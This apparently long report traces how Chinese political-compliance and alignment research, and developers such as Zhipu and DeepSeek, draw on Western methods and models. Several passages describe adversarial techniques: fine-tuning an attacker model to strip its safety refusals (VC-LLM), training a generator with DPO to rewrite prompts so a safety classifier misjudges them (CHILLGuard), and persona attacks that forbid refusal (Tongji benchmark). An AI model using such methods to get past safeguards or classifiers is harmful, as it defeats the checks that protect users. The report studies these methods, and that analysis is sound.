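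| Models | Number tested | Average share refused or hedged (percent) | Lowest and highest model (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 17 | 40.7 | 0 and 67.0 |
| Japanese, built on Qwen | 4 | 11.7 | 0 and 35.7 |
| Llama | 4 | 5.8 | 0 and 21.3 |

Evasion rates vary widely within each group. Two of the four Japanese models never refused or hedged, while the other two did so on 11 percent and 35.7 percent of the questions. One Llama 2 model accounts for nearly all the evasion in the Western group. Among the Chinese models, Baichuan's first 7-billion-parameter model never evaded a question, while Qwen 1.5 14B evaded two-thirds of them.

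Refusals don't clearly indicate political training here, because many of the questions are requests for help with something dishonest. One question is how to use false information and inflammatory rhetoric to win support for Uyghur independence, which a Western developer might also want its model to refuse. The text of some answers is clearer evidence. One Japanese model's answer described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China and included the Chinese government's opposition to separatism. Another model's answer described the Uyghur independence movement as illegal, violent and destructive. These positions are far more likely to come from Qwen than from the Japanese text added later.

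Ito and Takaguchi could not explain why two models had lost these traits and two had kept them, since all four had received further training on Japanese text. One possible reason is that some companies started from Alibaba's base model and others from its finished assistant, which had gone through political fine-tuning. They don't name the models, so readers can't check this.

They also asked their questions in simplified Chinese, which may have made the models sound more Chinese than they would to Japanese users. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper on tensions between the United States and China, found that every model it tested, whatever its country of origin, took a more pro-Chinese position in Mandarin than in English. The shift was about as large as the difference between models from different countries.

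Later studies of derivatives have mixed results. Ito and Takaguchi, in *Political Features of Qwen-Derived Large Language Models*, repeated the test with models from Southeast Asia and used a language model as an additional judge to catch evasions that contain no stock phrase. The original Qwen followed official narratives most closely, and several derivatives followed them less closely. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, is more pessimistic and finds that developers consistently struggled to remove Chinese political guidance from the models they built on. These results suggest that further training often weakens the political content but doesn't reliably remove it, and developers who don't test for it may not know what remains. Some of the Japanese derivatives are registered in a government-backed programme as "domestic base models".

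### American values in Chinese models

Chinese models also seem to have inherited something from the United States. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is by five researchers at universities in Hong Kong, one of whom also lists Sharif University of Technology in Iran. They gave two surveys of moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models. The first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The second consists of 19 questions from the World Values Survey on whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia or the death penalty can be justified.

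Each model answered each survey 20 times in every condition, in English and in Chinese, after being told that it was American, that it was Chinese, or nothing about its nationality. The average answers were compared with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American participants for the first survey, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American participants for the second.

Some people give high ratings to everything, so Haslett and colleagues first rescaled each set of answers to an average of 0 and the same spread. If $h_i$ is a person's rescaled answer to question $i$ and $m_i$ the model's, the similarity between them is

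$$\frac{\sum_i h_i m_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}}$$

The similarity ranges from −1 to 1. A person who rates three statements 5, 3 and 1 has a similarity of 1 with a model that rates them 4, 3 and 2, because both put them in the same order with even gaps. A person who rates them 1, 3 and 5 has a similarity of −1 with that model.

On both surveys, American and Chinese models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, similarity to American participants exceeded similarity to Chinese participants by about 0.32 for American models and 0.29 for Chinese models, calculated from the published coefficients. On the moral questionnaire, the gap did not differ significantly between the two groups of models. Asking in Chinese or assigning a Chinese identity reduced the gap only slightly.

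Much of the gap came from a few subjects. Americans and models gave their highest ratings to statements about care, while Chinese participants gave these only average ratings. Like Americans, the models rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment and wrongly claiming benefits as less justifiable.

#### Did the training methods carry the values?

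Haslett and colleagues say they can only speculate about the cause, but they suggest that English text on the web, distillation from American models and training methods designed in the United States all contribute. They point out that the common aim of making models helpful, honest and harmless resembles the questionnaire's idea of care.

The algorithms probably don't carry values between Western and Chinese models, since they would train a model to disapprove of divorce if the raters preferred that. The Peking University team combined an algorithm based on PPO with its own definitions of harm. The political-compliance project VC-LLM even started from the weights of Meta's Llama.

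Moral assumptions more plausibly spread through definitions and labels. Fudan's MOSS took its three aims from Anthropic, and GPT-4 scored every answer in UltraFeedback. A Chinese developer who uses such material may adopt the assumptions in it. But this doesn't easily explain Baichuan 2, one of the Chinese models in the study. Baichuan trained its reward model only on answers from its own models, and the finished model still answered more like the American participants.

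Pretraining text could have had the same effect. *How Chinese are Chinese Language Models?* (2024) lists English alongside Chinese as a main language in the training data of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek's. Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of web text is in English. People who write at length online may also be more liberal than their compatriots.

The comparison is also limited to participants from two countries, so it can show that models resemble Americans more than Chinese people, but not that their values are specifically American. They might resemble Swedes or Canadians even more. The moral questionnaire also doesn't separate the two nationalities perfectly. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese participants. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found a much stronger American lean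 than this in all 20 models.

Haslett and colleagues tested finished assistants, so their results can't separate these causes. Surveying base models before post-training would help. If they already answered like Americans, the pretraining text would be the main source. Researchers could then train two copies of one base model with the same algorithm, using Chinese raters for one and American raters for the other. Any difference between the copies would show how much the raters contribute.

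The surveys also left out political regimes, the subject Chinese regulators care about most, partly because the World Values Survey lacks Chinese answers on it. Chinese models can differ from others on this subject. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek was the only model that did not agree that China fails to respect minority rights, and it supported the Chinese government on four topics. France's Mistral supported it on two. Every model changed its position at least once when a question was reworded, so a single answer is weak evidence of a model's stance. Still, Chinese developers have trained models to support Beijing on the subjects it cares about, despite any American values they have taken in with their data and methods.

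## What do Chinese papers on political compliance build on?

China's rules require companies to train or filter their public models so that the answers respect the state's political limits. Some of the research behind this is public. Five papers and the documentation of one industrial project describe how researchers in China build training data, content filters and tests for this purpose, or for Chinese values more broadly. These researchers take most of their methods from American researchers and most of their models from Chinese developers. The five papers make little use of the best-known alignment algorithms. None trains a model with RLHF, PPO or GRPO, and only one uses DPO.

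### What the rules demand

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Anyone who offers such a service to the Chinese public must uphold core socialist values and must not generate content that incites subversion or separatism. Providers also register their models with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, cite 663 registered models by 1 December 2025.

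In February 2024 a standards committee set numerical requirements for these duties in a technical document, TC260-003. It lists 31 risks in five groups, beginning with violations of core socialist values. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The refusal tests that Ito and Takaguchi summarized use two more sets of at least 500 questions each, one with questions a model must refuse and one with questions it must answer. The second set covers topics such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company cannot pass by making its model avoid politics altogether. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded the document in November 2025.

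None of these texts prescribes an algorithm. A company can use keyword filters, a separate classifier, further training or all three.

### VC-LLM

The most explicit published attempt to train a model for political compliance comes from Minzu University of China in Beijing. *Adversarial Alignment* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes VC-LLM, a "value-consistent" model for questions about sovereignty, human rights, religion, politics and ethnicity. The researchers started from Llama-3-Chinese-8B, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Chinese developers had trained further on Chinese text.

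The researchers first continued training the model to predict the next word, using 33.7 gigabytes of mostly official text. This consisted of 21 gigabytes of news reports, 8 gigabytes of policies and meeting records, 4.7 gigabytes of text from government websites, and 18 megabytes of textbooks.

Then they fine-tuned the model on 940,168 examples. Zhipu's GLM-4-9B generated about 605,000 of them from official documents. Another 212,000 came from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app, and about 22,600 from the Foreign Ministry's press conferences. They added about 100,500 general examples, from Stanford's Alpaca and a Chinese version of it, to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

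Some examples are plain questions and answers, and in others the model learns to rebut a statement. For instance, the team used an article about relations between Pakistan and China to produce the false statement that Pakistan is neutral on Taiwan. The model learns to reply that this is incorrect and that Pakistan firmly supports the One-China principle.

#### Attacker, Actor and Critic

For the last stage, Gao and colleagues had three Chinese models produce harder examples from a list of sensitive words, such as "Taiwan":

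1. The Attacker, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, writes a provocative question or statement.
2. The Actor, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, answers it. Its instructions tell it to take China's side, correct "mistakes" and avoid traps.
3. The Critic, GLM-4-9B, throws out answers that are incomplete, evasive or lack a clear stance.

The Beijing team instructed the Attacker to write deceptive text that smears China. A model with ordinary safety training might refuse, so they fine-tuned the Attacker on harmful answers from the data that Peking University had published with Safe RLHF. They took this idea from a 2023 paper in which researchers at Princeton and other American institutions warned that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intends it.

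The team fine-tuned VC-LLM on 64,238 samples produced by the three models. In all three stages, they used LoRA, a Microsoft method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The procedure is called "adversarial alignment" but uses no reward model, preference pairs or reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2022 paper on RLHF but do not use its method, and they took only the data from Safe RLHF.

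The Critic's rule against evasion distinguishes VC-LLM from a model that refuses to answer. When asked whether China's defence in the 1969 battle with Soviet troops over Zhenbao Island was justifiable, GPT-4o gave several perspectives but no verdict, while VC-LLM answered that the Chinese military had acted to safeguard national sovereignty and territorial integrity. When given a prompt about the oppression of human rights, VC-LLM denied that there was any in Xinjiang.

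#### The scores

The team tested the models with 174 questions, each in Chinese and in English. Qwen2.5-7B scored the answers from 0 to 5. It gave 5 to answers that fully took China's side, 3 to neutral answers, 1 to answers that contradicted China's position or contained falsehoods, and 0 to refusals. Its scores exactly matched those of human raters about 87 percent of the time and were within one point at least 96 percent of the time.

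| Model | Chinese (out of 870) | English (out of 870) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B after the adversarial stage | 846 | 848 |
| VC-LLM | 836 | 799 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, unmodified | 766 | 626 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unmodified | 733 | 576 |
| VC-LLM before the adversarial stage | 648 | 359 |
| GPT-4o | 498 | 365 |

GPT-4o averaged 2.86 points per question in Chinese, close to the neutral score. Alibaba's unmodified models already leaned strongly towards Beijing, at least in Chinese.

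Political training in one language evidently doesn't carry over to another by itself. After training on 33.7 gigabytes of official text and 940,168 examples, VC-LLM still scored slightly below GPT-4o on the English questions. Training on the final 64,238 samples, which included both languages, then more than doubled its score.

It also doesn't supply facts. VC-LLM took China's side on Zhenbao Island but got the time and place of the fighting wrong.

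#### Replacing the American weights

The top row of the table comes from a test of whether the method works on other models. Gao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the same adversarial training, and it outscored VC-LLM in both languages. Its score before this training was the same as the unmodified Qwen's, so it was apparently never trained on the official text or the 940,168 examples. If so, one round of fine-tuning on samples written by Chinese models was enough to match all three stages of the Llama model's training.

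Qwen's ten-point lead in Chinese is too small to mean much, and the judge was scoring a retrained copy of itself. But the Chinese base model still did at least about as well as the American one, so the team could have left out Meta's weights without getting a worse result. Using Llama may even have been a disadvantage, because VC-LLM was still behind the unmodified Qwen when the final stage began.

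### CHILLGuard

Instead of retraining its model, a company can put a classifier in front of it. *CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one that labels each user prompt as safe or as one of 31 kinds of harm. The team comes mainly from Tsinghua University, with members at three other Chinese universities and a company in Shenzhen.

Yu and colleagues list 31 categories in five groups. The first category is inciting subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system. Others include damaging the national image, undermining national unity, terrorism, pornography, age discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. They present the list as their own and ground it in several Chinese laws, but its groups and categories correspond to the risks in TC260-003. A classifier based on this list therefore helps a company with the official tests as well as with ordinary moderation.

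#### Harmful prompts on demand

The main difficulty for Yu and colleagues was a lack of realistic harmful prompts in Chinese. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to expand a list of keywords to 2,480, then used the keywords to collect about 480,000 texts from Quora, X and Weibo. Next they needed a model that would turn these texts into harmful questions without refusing. VC-LLM's developers had solved the same problem by fine-tuning, but Yu and colleagues downloaded one of the Dolphin models, which the American developer Eric Hartford and his partners train to follow instructions without the usual safety refusals.

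The team also obtained 46,742 prompts that real users had typed into services run by what it calls authoritative institutions. It kept a few thousand and rewrote the rest using tricks common on the Chinese internet, such as homophones, irony and historical allusions. This produced 109,312 further samples, about 24 percent of the 456,752 in the training and test sets combined. These samples depend on Chinese users and access to Chinese services, so an American publication could hardly have supplied them.

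Four Chinese models voted on whether each prompt was safe, and DeepSeek-V3.2 broke ties and assigned the categories. More training material came from two existing collections, including PolyGuard, which Carnegie Mellon University and others created.

#### DPO for the opponent

CHILLGuard's classifier is a Qwen3 model trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The team uses DPO to train a second Dolphin model to rewrite prompts so that the classifier misjudges them. The two models improve in turn, an approach the team adapted from DuoGuard, a 2025 paper led by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles.

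The generator rewrites each prompt four times and scores the quality of the results. A good rewrite that the classifier misclassifies becomes the chosen answer in a DPO pair, and one that it classifies correctly becomes the rejected answer. After training on these pairs, the generator produces new rewrites, and the team trains a fresh classifier on them and the original data.

Yu and colleagues changed one detail of DPO. The weight $\beta$ of the KL penalty normally remains fixed. They adjust it for each batch of pairs:

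$$\beta_M = \beta \cdot \frac{\sigma(\overline{R}_{\mathrm{batch}})}{\sigma(\overline{R})}$$

Here $\overline{R}_{\mathrm{batch}}$ is the average margin between chosen and rejected answers in the batch, excluding outliers, and $\overline{R}$ is a running average over earlier batches. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the running average is 0.3. A hard batch with a margin of 0.1 lowers $\beta$ to 0.091, which lets the generator change more. An easy batch with a margin of 0.5 raises $\beta$ to 0.108. The formula gives every pair in a batch the same $\beta$, although the team explains it as an adjustment to each example. The team cites DAMA, a 2025 method led from the University of Science and Technology of China, for the problem with a fixed $\beta$.

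The published comparisons make it possible to estimate what DPO contributed. The figures are F1 scores, which are high only if a classifier both catches most harmful prompts and raises few false alarms:

| Training data for the classifier | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 63.80 | 79.89 | 78.87 |
| With rewrites from the untrained generator | 77.43 | 85.46 | 84.42 |
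| With rewrites from a generator trained with standard DPO | 72.57 | 88.45 | 88.85 |
| With rewrites from a generator trained with the modified DPO | 82.72 | 89.43 | 89.77 |

Standard DPO raised the scores of the two larger classifiers by three to four points and lowered the smallest one's by nearly five. The modified version raised scores at every size. Even without any DPO, the largest classifier scored well above Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the best existing filter in the test, at 77.44. Stanford's DPO therefore improved CHILLGuard, but CHILLGuard would have led the team's own test without it. That test favours CHILLGuard because the test labels come from the same procedure as the training data.

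Most American filters did badly on the political categories. On incitement to subversion, Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 13.90 and Google's 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma scored 1.12, compared with 78.53 for Qwen3Guard and 90.00 for CHILLGuard. PolyGuard's filter scored highest of the American filters, at 51.92. Yu and colleagues attribute the poor results to lists of harms that developers designed around Western norms. A censor who downloads an American safety filter gets a working classifier but still has to supply many of the political judgements.

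### Where the values come from

Two other projects concentrate on those judgements. *CValues* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from Alibaba and Beijing Jiaotong University, is an early test of whether Chinese models' answers reflect Chinese values. It is about social responsibility more than Party politics. Only 59 of its 1,300 safety prompts cover "sensitive topics", such as women's rights and LGBT people. Another 800 questions come from experts in fields such as law, psychology and environmental science.

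Xu and colleagues had people mark the answers, arguing that InstructGPT and ChatGPT might be inaccurate on Chinese culture and policy. But they used ChatGPT to help build their multiple-choice test, which needed a safe and an unsafe answer to each question. When they had only one, ChatGPT rewrote it into the other. They also used it to expand the prompts for a set of 145,000 answer pairs, following Self-Instruct, a procedure from the University of Washington and others in which a model writes new tasks from a few examples. These Alibaba researchers openly used an American model to write contrasting answers years before Anthropic accused DeepSeek of having Claude produce "censorship-safe" material.

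ChatGPT also came first in their human evaluation, with 96.9 percent of its answers judged safe, compared with 95.3 percent for the best Chinese model. An American assistant can do very well by Chinese standards when the test leaves out Party politics.

#### American rules under socialist values

*C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other institutions in Beijing, divides the twelve core socialist values into 50 narrower ones and collects 257,609 "rules of thumb", short statements that judge an action. Both the term and the format come from Social Chemistry 101, an American collection of everyday social norms that the University of Washington and the Allen Institute published in 2020.

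They also took many of the rules themselves from American sources. They used Qwen2.5-72B to search Social Chemistry 101 and a second American collection, the Moral Integrity Corpus, for rules that fitted the official values, and kept 71,411. Another 190,678 came from Chinese sources, including the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the *People's Daily*. American rules therefore made up 27 percent of the corpus before the final checks. Forty annotators reviewed 36,000 rules and found only 204 that conflicted with the official framework. Most everyday moral rules therefore appear compatible with core socialist values, at least after a Chinese model has filtered them.

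The differences appear on subjects where Chinese and American rules disagree. Wu and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a model chooses between an answer based on a C-VARC rule, one based on a contrasting American rule, and a distractor. On drugs, all seven models chose the Chinese option at least 97 percent of the time. On politics, the three Chinese models chose it 80 to 86 percent of the time, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each 47 percent, Claude 29 percent and Gemini 25 percent. Five Chinese annotators averaged 86 percent.

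To test whether the rules help in training, Wu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write two sets of 5,000 questions, one from the names of values alone and one from values together with concrete rules. DeepSeek then answered the questions without seeing the rules. On a Chinese test of moral judgement, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the set written with rules raised its score from 81.5 to 86.1 percent, while the set written without them raised it to 83.1 percent. Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 62.9 to 66.0 percent with the rule-based set, and its score fell with the other. Both models were fine-tuned with LoRA, so the gain came from better questions rather than a better algorithm. The Chinese model also started out stronger, as it had in the VC-LLM experiment.

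### Testing for compliance

The benchmark by Cui and colleagues at Tongji University in Shanghai applies the official rules most directly. Computer scientists and legal scholars put 2,303 questions in Chinese to 20 models. Of these, 2,100 came from a test suite that Fudan University and a Chinese standards institute published in 2024. The legal scholars added the other 203, which are about the Chinese constitution.

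Three models judged each answer independently, and the majority decided. Only one, Qwen3.5-Plus, is Chinese; the others are OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Legal experts corrected a sample of the cases where the judges disagreed. DeepSeek's chat model then turned the corrections into written guidance, which changed the judges' instructions but not their parameters.

On 249 answers that experts had also marked, GPT-5.4-nano alone found 59 percent of the violations. With guidance from 50 corrections, it found 82 percent, and the three judges together found 95 percent. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 22 violations, in which case each violation counts for more than four percentage points. The results still suggest that a small, cheap American model can apply Chinese content rules once someone has explained them.

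Five of the 11 foreign models met the compliance threshold. Some of the individual results are surprising:

| Model | Developer | Compliant answers (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Anthropic | 98.3 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 98.0 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 96.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 95.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu | 91.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 84.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 76.0 |
| Yi 34B | 01.AI | 73.2 |

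A refusal can count as compliant in this test, though it would earn no points in the VC-LLM test. Cui and colleagues attribute the high scores of the most cautious models to refusals, so Claude's first place doesn't mean that it agrees with the Party. Many of the questions concern crime, discrimination or privacy, so Western safety training already satisfies part of what Chinese regulators want. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was widest on the constitution and core socialist values.

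Attacks also reduced compliance more in foreign models than in Chinese ones. In a separate test, the researchers told the models to adopt a dangerous persona and then forbade them to refuse, using two techniques from an American study of such attacks. Compliance fell from 89 to 61 percent among the foreign models and from 97 to 91 percent among the Chinese ones.

### Huawei's version of DeepSeek

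It is harder to trace what industrial work builds on. In September 2025 Huawei announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had developed with Zhejiang University to avoid politically sensitive topics. Eduardo Baptista reported for Reuters that Huawei called the model "nearly 100% successful" in preventing discussion of such topics and said it had used 1,000 of its Ascend chips for the training. DeepSeek does not appear to have been involved in the project.

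*DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, the Chinese-language documentation for a project by Zhejiang University and Huawei, describes the training in a few lines and cites no research. The developers built a Chinese and English dataset from Chinese and foreign laws and "core values", with safe answers and the reasoning that leads to them. They used it for supervised training, then applied reinforcement learning with "RLHF and other methods". They don't name an algorithm or describe the reward. Outsiders can download the weights and run their own tests, but the documentation includes no figures.

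Of the six projects, only this one reports using RLHF to train its model. The method is American, while the base model, the chips and Huawei's training software, MindSpeed-LLM, are Chinese. But the software list also includes PyTorch, which Meta created.

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) describes another model called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, from the state-owned company China Unicom. That team also gave safety training to the smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, some built on Qwen and others on Llama.

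### A tally of what they used

Reference lists mix works that researchers used with works they cite only as a courtesy or for background. CValues and the Tongji benchmark both cite the InstructGPT paper, for example, although neither project trained a model with its method. The following tally is new and counts only what researchers used to build the five papers' data, models or tests. It excludes raw text, tests that only measured results, and general software for search, translation or comparing texts. Each model family counts once per project.

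| Project | Western works used | Chinese works used |
|---|---|---|
| CValues, 2023 | ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2022); Self-Instruct (University of Washington and others, 2022) | Safety-Prompts (Tsinghua, 2023); ChatGLM-6B (Tsinghua, 2023); BELLE (Beike, 2023); ChatPLUG (Alibaba, 2023) |
| C-VARC, 2025 | Social Chemistry 101 (University of Washington and Allen Institute, 2020); Moral Integrity Corpus (Georgia Tech and others, 2022); LoRA (Microsoft, 2021); Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2024 and 2025); DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek, 2026); FLAMES (Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan, 2024); Chinese Moral Sentence Dataset (Beijing Language and Culture University, 2021) |
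| VC-LLM, 2026 | Llama 3 (Meta, 2024); Alpaca data (Stanford, 2023); LoRA (Microsoft, 2021); finding that fine-tuning weakens safety training (Princeton and others, 2023) | Safe RLHF data (Peking University, 2023); Qwen2.5 (Alibaba, 2024); GLM-4 (Zhipu and Tsinghua, 2024) |
| CHILLGuard, 2026 | DPO (Stanford, 2023); DuoGuard (University of California, Los Angeles, and others, 2025); Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google, 2026); Dolphin (Hartford and partners, 2024 and 2025); PolyGuard data (Carnegie Mellon and others, 2025) | DAMA (University of Science and Technology of China and others, 2025); Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025); GLM-4.7 (Zhipu, 2025); InternVL3.5 (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025); Yi-1.5 (01.AI, 2024); DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek, 2025) |
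| Tongji benchmark, 2026 | GPT-5.4-nano (OpenAI, 2026); Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google, 2026); jailbreak prompts (Washington University in St. Louis and others, 2024) | Test suite (Fudan and a standards institute, 2024); Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 (Alibaba, 2024 and 2026); DeepSeek chat model (DeepSeek) |

OpenGuardrails, the second outside collection in CHILLGuard's training set, is missing because its institutional origin is unclear. The remaining 38 entries divide almost evenly between Western and Chinese works, but the balance differs greatly by type:

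| Type | Western | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and findings | 7 | 1 |
| Datasets | 4 | 5 |
| Model families | 7 | 14 |

The first row supports the premise that Chinese compliance work draws on Western publications. But three of the seven entries are general fine-tuning tools (LoRA twice and Self-Instruct once). A ban on publishing alignment and safety research would at most have affected the other four: DPO, DuoGuard, the jailbreak prompts and the finding about fine-tuning. The last two come from papers that warned developers about weaknesses in their models, and even cautious safety researchers usually want such research published.

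The papers also don't necessarily need all the Western work they use, as Llama in VC-LLM and DPO in CHILLGuard show. Nobody has tried removing the other Western entries, though some have obvious replacements. For instance, Tongji's researchers could have used three Chinese models as judges, as CHILLGuard's team used four to label its prompts.

Five papers are a very small sample beside 663 registered models. Most compliance work takes place inside companies that publish nothing about it. These companies may rely on keyword lists and filters more than university researchers do, or they may equally use RLHF more, as Huawei says it did. All five papers are in English, the language of the large AI conferences, whose reviewers expect authors to discuss American research. The tally includes no papers from Chinese journals, which may draw more on domestic work.

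## Do Chinese developers still depend on Western alignment publications?

Large Chinese developers now take most of their new training algorithms from one another. They still use American datasets, tests and commercial models, and most of the outside ideas that they acknowledge about how a model should behave are American. By contrast, university researchers working on political compliance took nearly all their outside methods from Western papers. The evidence on developers comes from their technical reports, which describe how they trained a model and cite some of the work they used.

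### GLM-5, component by component

Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University released GLM-5, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, in February 2026. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the team first fine-tuned the base model on examples. It then ran three rounds of reinforcement learning: one for reasoning, one for agent tasks such as repairing software, and one for general conversation. Finally, it used distillation to restore skills that the model had partly lost during earlier training.

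For each component, the table lists the work that the team cites or names. If that work is not Chinese, the last column gives a Chinese alternative that already existed.

| Component | Outside work | Origin | Chinese alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | none cited | common knowledge by 2023 | not needed |
| Reasoning before every reply and tool call | Claude's documentation | Anthropic, United States | none known |
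| Reinforcement learning algorithm | GRPO | DeepSeek, 2024 | not needed |
| Correction for mismatched probabilities | IcePop | Ant Group, 2025 | not needed |
| Higher upper clipping limit | none cited, but the values match DAPO's | ByteDance, Tsinghua and University of Hong Kong, 2025 | not needed |
| Mathematics and science problems | Nemotron-Math and OpenMathReasoning | NVIDIA, 2025 | DAPO's 17,000 mathematics problems |
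| Programming problems | TACO | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, 2023 | not needed |
| Programming problems | SYNTHETIC-2 | Prime Intellect, United States, 2025 | TACO |
| Selection of hard problems | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | OpenAI and Google, 2025 | repeated attempts by Zhipu's own model |
| Rewards for general conversation | none cited | common knowledge by 2023 | not needed |
| Final distillation | four works, including MiniLLM and a post by Thinking Machines | Tsinghua and Microsoft, 2023; United States, 2025 | Alibaba's distillation for Qwen3, 2025 |
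| Training framework | slime | Tsinghua and Zhipu | not needed |

#### The algorithm is Chinese

GLM-5's reasoning round uses GRPO with 32 answers per question. The team combined it with IcePop, Ant Group's correction for the mismatch between the probabilities from the writing and training packages. Let $m$ be the training package's probability divided by the writing package's. IcePop multiplies the token's share of the update by

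$$w(m) = \begin{cases} m & \text{if } \tfrac{1}{2} \le m \le 2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with the limits that Zhipu chose. If the writing package gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the training package gives it 0.11, $m$ is 1.1 and the token counts slightly more than usual. If the training package gives it 0.25, $m$ is 2.5 and the software ignores the token. Zhipu removed the KL penalty from Ant Group's version to speed up learning.

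The team went further for agent tasks, which can take so long that the model's weights change several times before the agent finishes. It compares each token's current probability with the one recorded when the model generated it, and drops the token if the two are too far apart. This avoids storing the many old versions of the model needed to calculate PPO's ratio in the usual way. The team also discards attempts that began under too old a version. It says this method resembles IcePop but is simpler and more stable.

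Some of the problems Zhipu had to solve also came from Chinese designs. GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which the model picks the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions instead of reading all of them. Fast software for this selection sometimes picked different positions when it repeated a calculation, and reinforcement learning then failed after only a few steps. The team switched to a slower function from PyTorch, Meta's software library, that always picks the same positions. A Western alignment paper would have been little help with this unless it came from a team that had trained a model with DeepSeek's architecture.

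#### What Zhipu still took from America

To find mathematics and science problems that were difficult but solvable, Zhipu kept those that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. The team calls the stronger models "teacher models" but doesn't report training GLM-5 on their answers.

Zhipu had a way to do this without American models. For *GLM-4.5* (2025), published the previous August, the team tested a second stage of training on problems that a model had missed in eight attempts but solved at least once in 512. On a small experimental model, the second stage kept scores rising after training on moderately difficult problems had stopped helping. Making 512 attempts at a problem takes far more computing power than asking a better model, so the American models probably saved Zhipu money.

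GLM-5 also reasons before each call to a software tool, for example between two web searches. The team credits the idea to Anthropic's documentation for Claude. This is the clearest case in GLM-5 of a recent American idea about how a model should work, and it came from a manual for paying customers, which Anthropic could hardly withhold while selling the feature.

American models were hardest to replace in testing. Zhipu found that scores on BrowseComp, an OpenAI test of web research, depended on which model graded the answers, and that open models could be biased graders. It chose OpenAI's o3-mini because its grades agreed best with human grades. It also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade translations. Neither use directly changed the parameters of Zhipu's model, but a developer who measures progress with an American grader will tend to keep the changes that raise its scores.

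#### The last round

The final distillation is the one training method in GLM-5 with a recent American source. GLM-5 writes an answer, and one of its own earlier versions serves as the teacher. Each token's advantage is

$$A = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}}{\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training. If the model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the advantage is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it only 0.05, the advantage is −1.39. The model therefore gets a separate signal for every token, and Zhipu needs only one answer per prompt instead of GRPO's 32.

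The works cited for this method include MiniLLM, by researchers at Tsinghua and Microsoft, and a 2025 post by the American company Thinking Machines. Minlie Huang of Tsinghua, a co-author of MiniLLM, was an adviser on Zhipu's GLM-5, so Zhipu could have managed without the American post.

#### How much the trace can prove

If Western researchers had published no alignment work since the start of 2025, the GLM-5 team would have lacked the Thinking Machines post and the American problem sets, but it would still have had its reinforcement learning algorithm, its correction for mismatched probabilities and its framework. The loss would probably have been modest, since the post and the problem sets each had at least a partial Chinese replacement.

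However, a citation shows only the influence that a team acknowledges. Engineers may have read dozens of Western papers that helped them avoid dead ends, and few would list those in a technical report. Older American methods also go uncited once everyone knows them. *GLM-4.5*, for example, uses the American terms RLHF and RLAIF for rewards from human and AI feedback, but cites no source for either in that passage.

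That earlier model fits the same pattern. Zhipu trained it using GRPO without the KL penalty and weighted all tokens equally in its programming runs, as DAPO does. The team also tested a recommendation from earlier outside research to start with short answers and raise the length limit in stages. This made the model lose its ability to write long answers, and starting at the full limit of 64,000 tokens worked better.

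### DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024

DeepSeek was already drawing less on current Western alignment research fourteen months before GLM-5. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a short post-training phase that used about 5,000 of the project's 2.8 million GPU hours. DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on 1.5 million examples, using an internal version of its R1 model to help produce the reasoning examples. For subjects such as creative writing, its previous chat model wrote the answers and people checked them.

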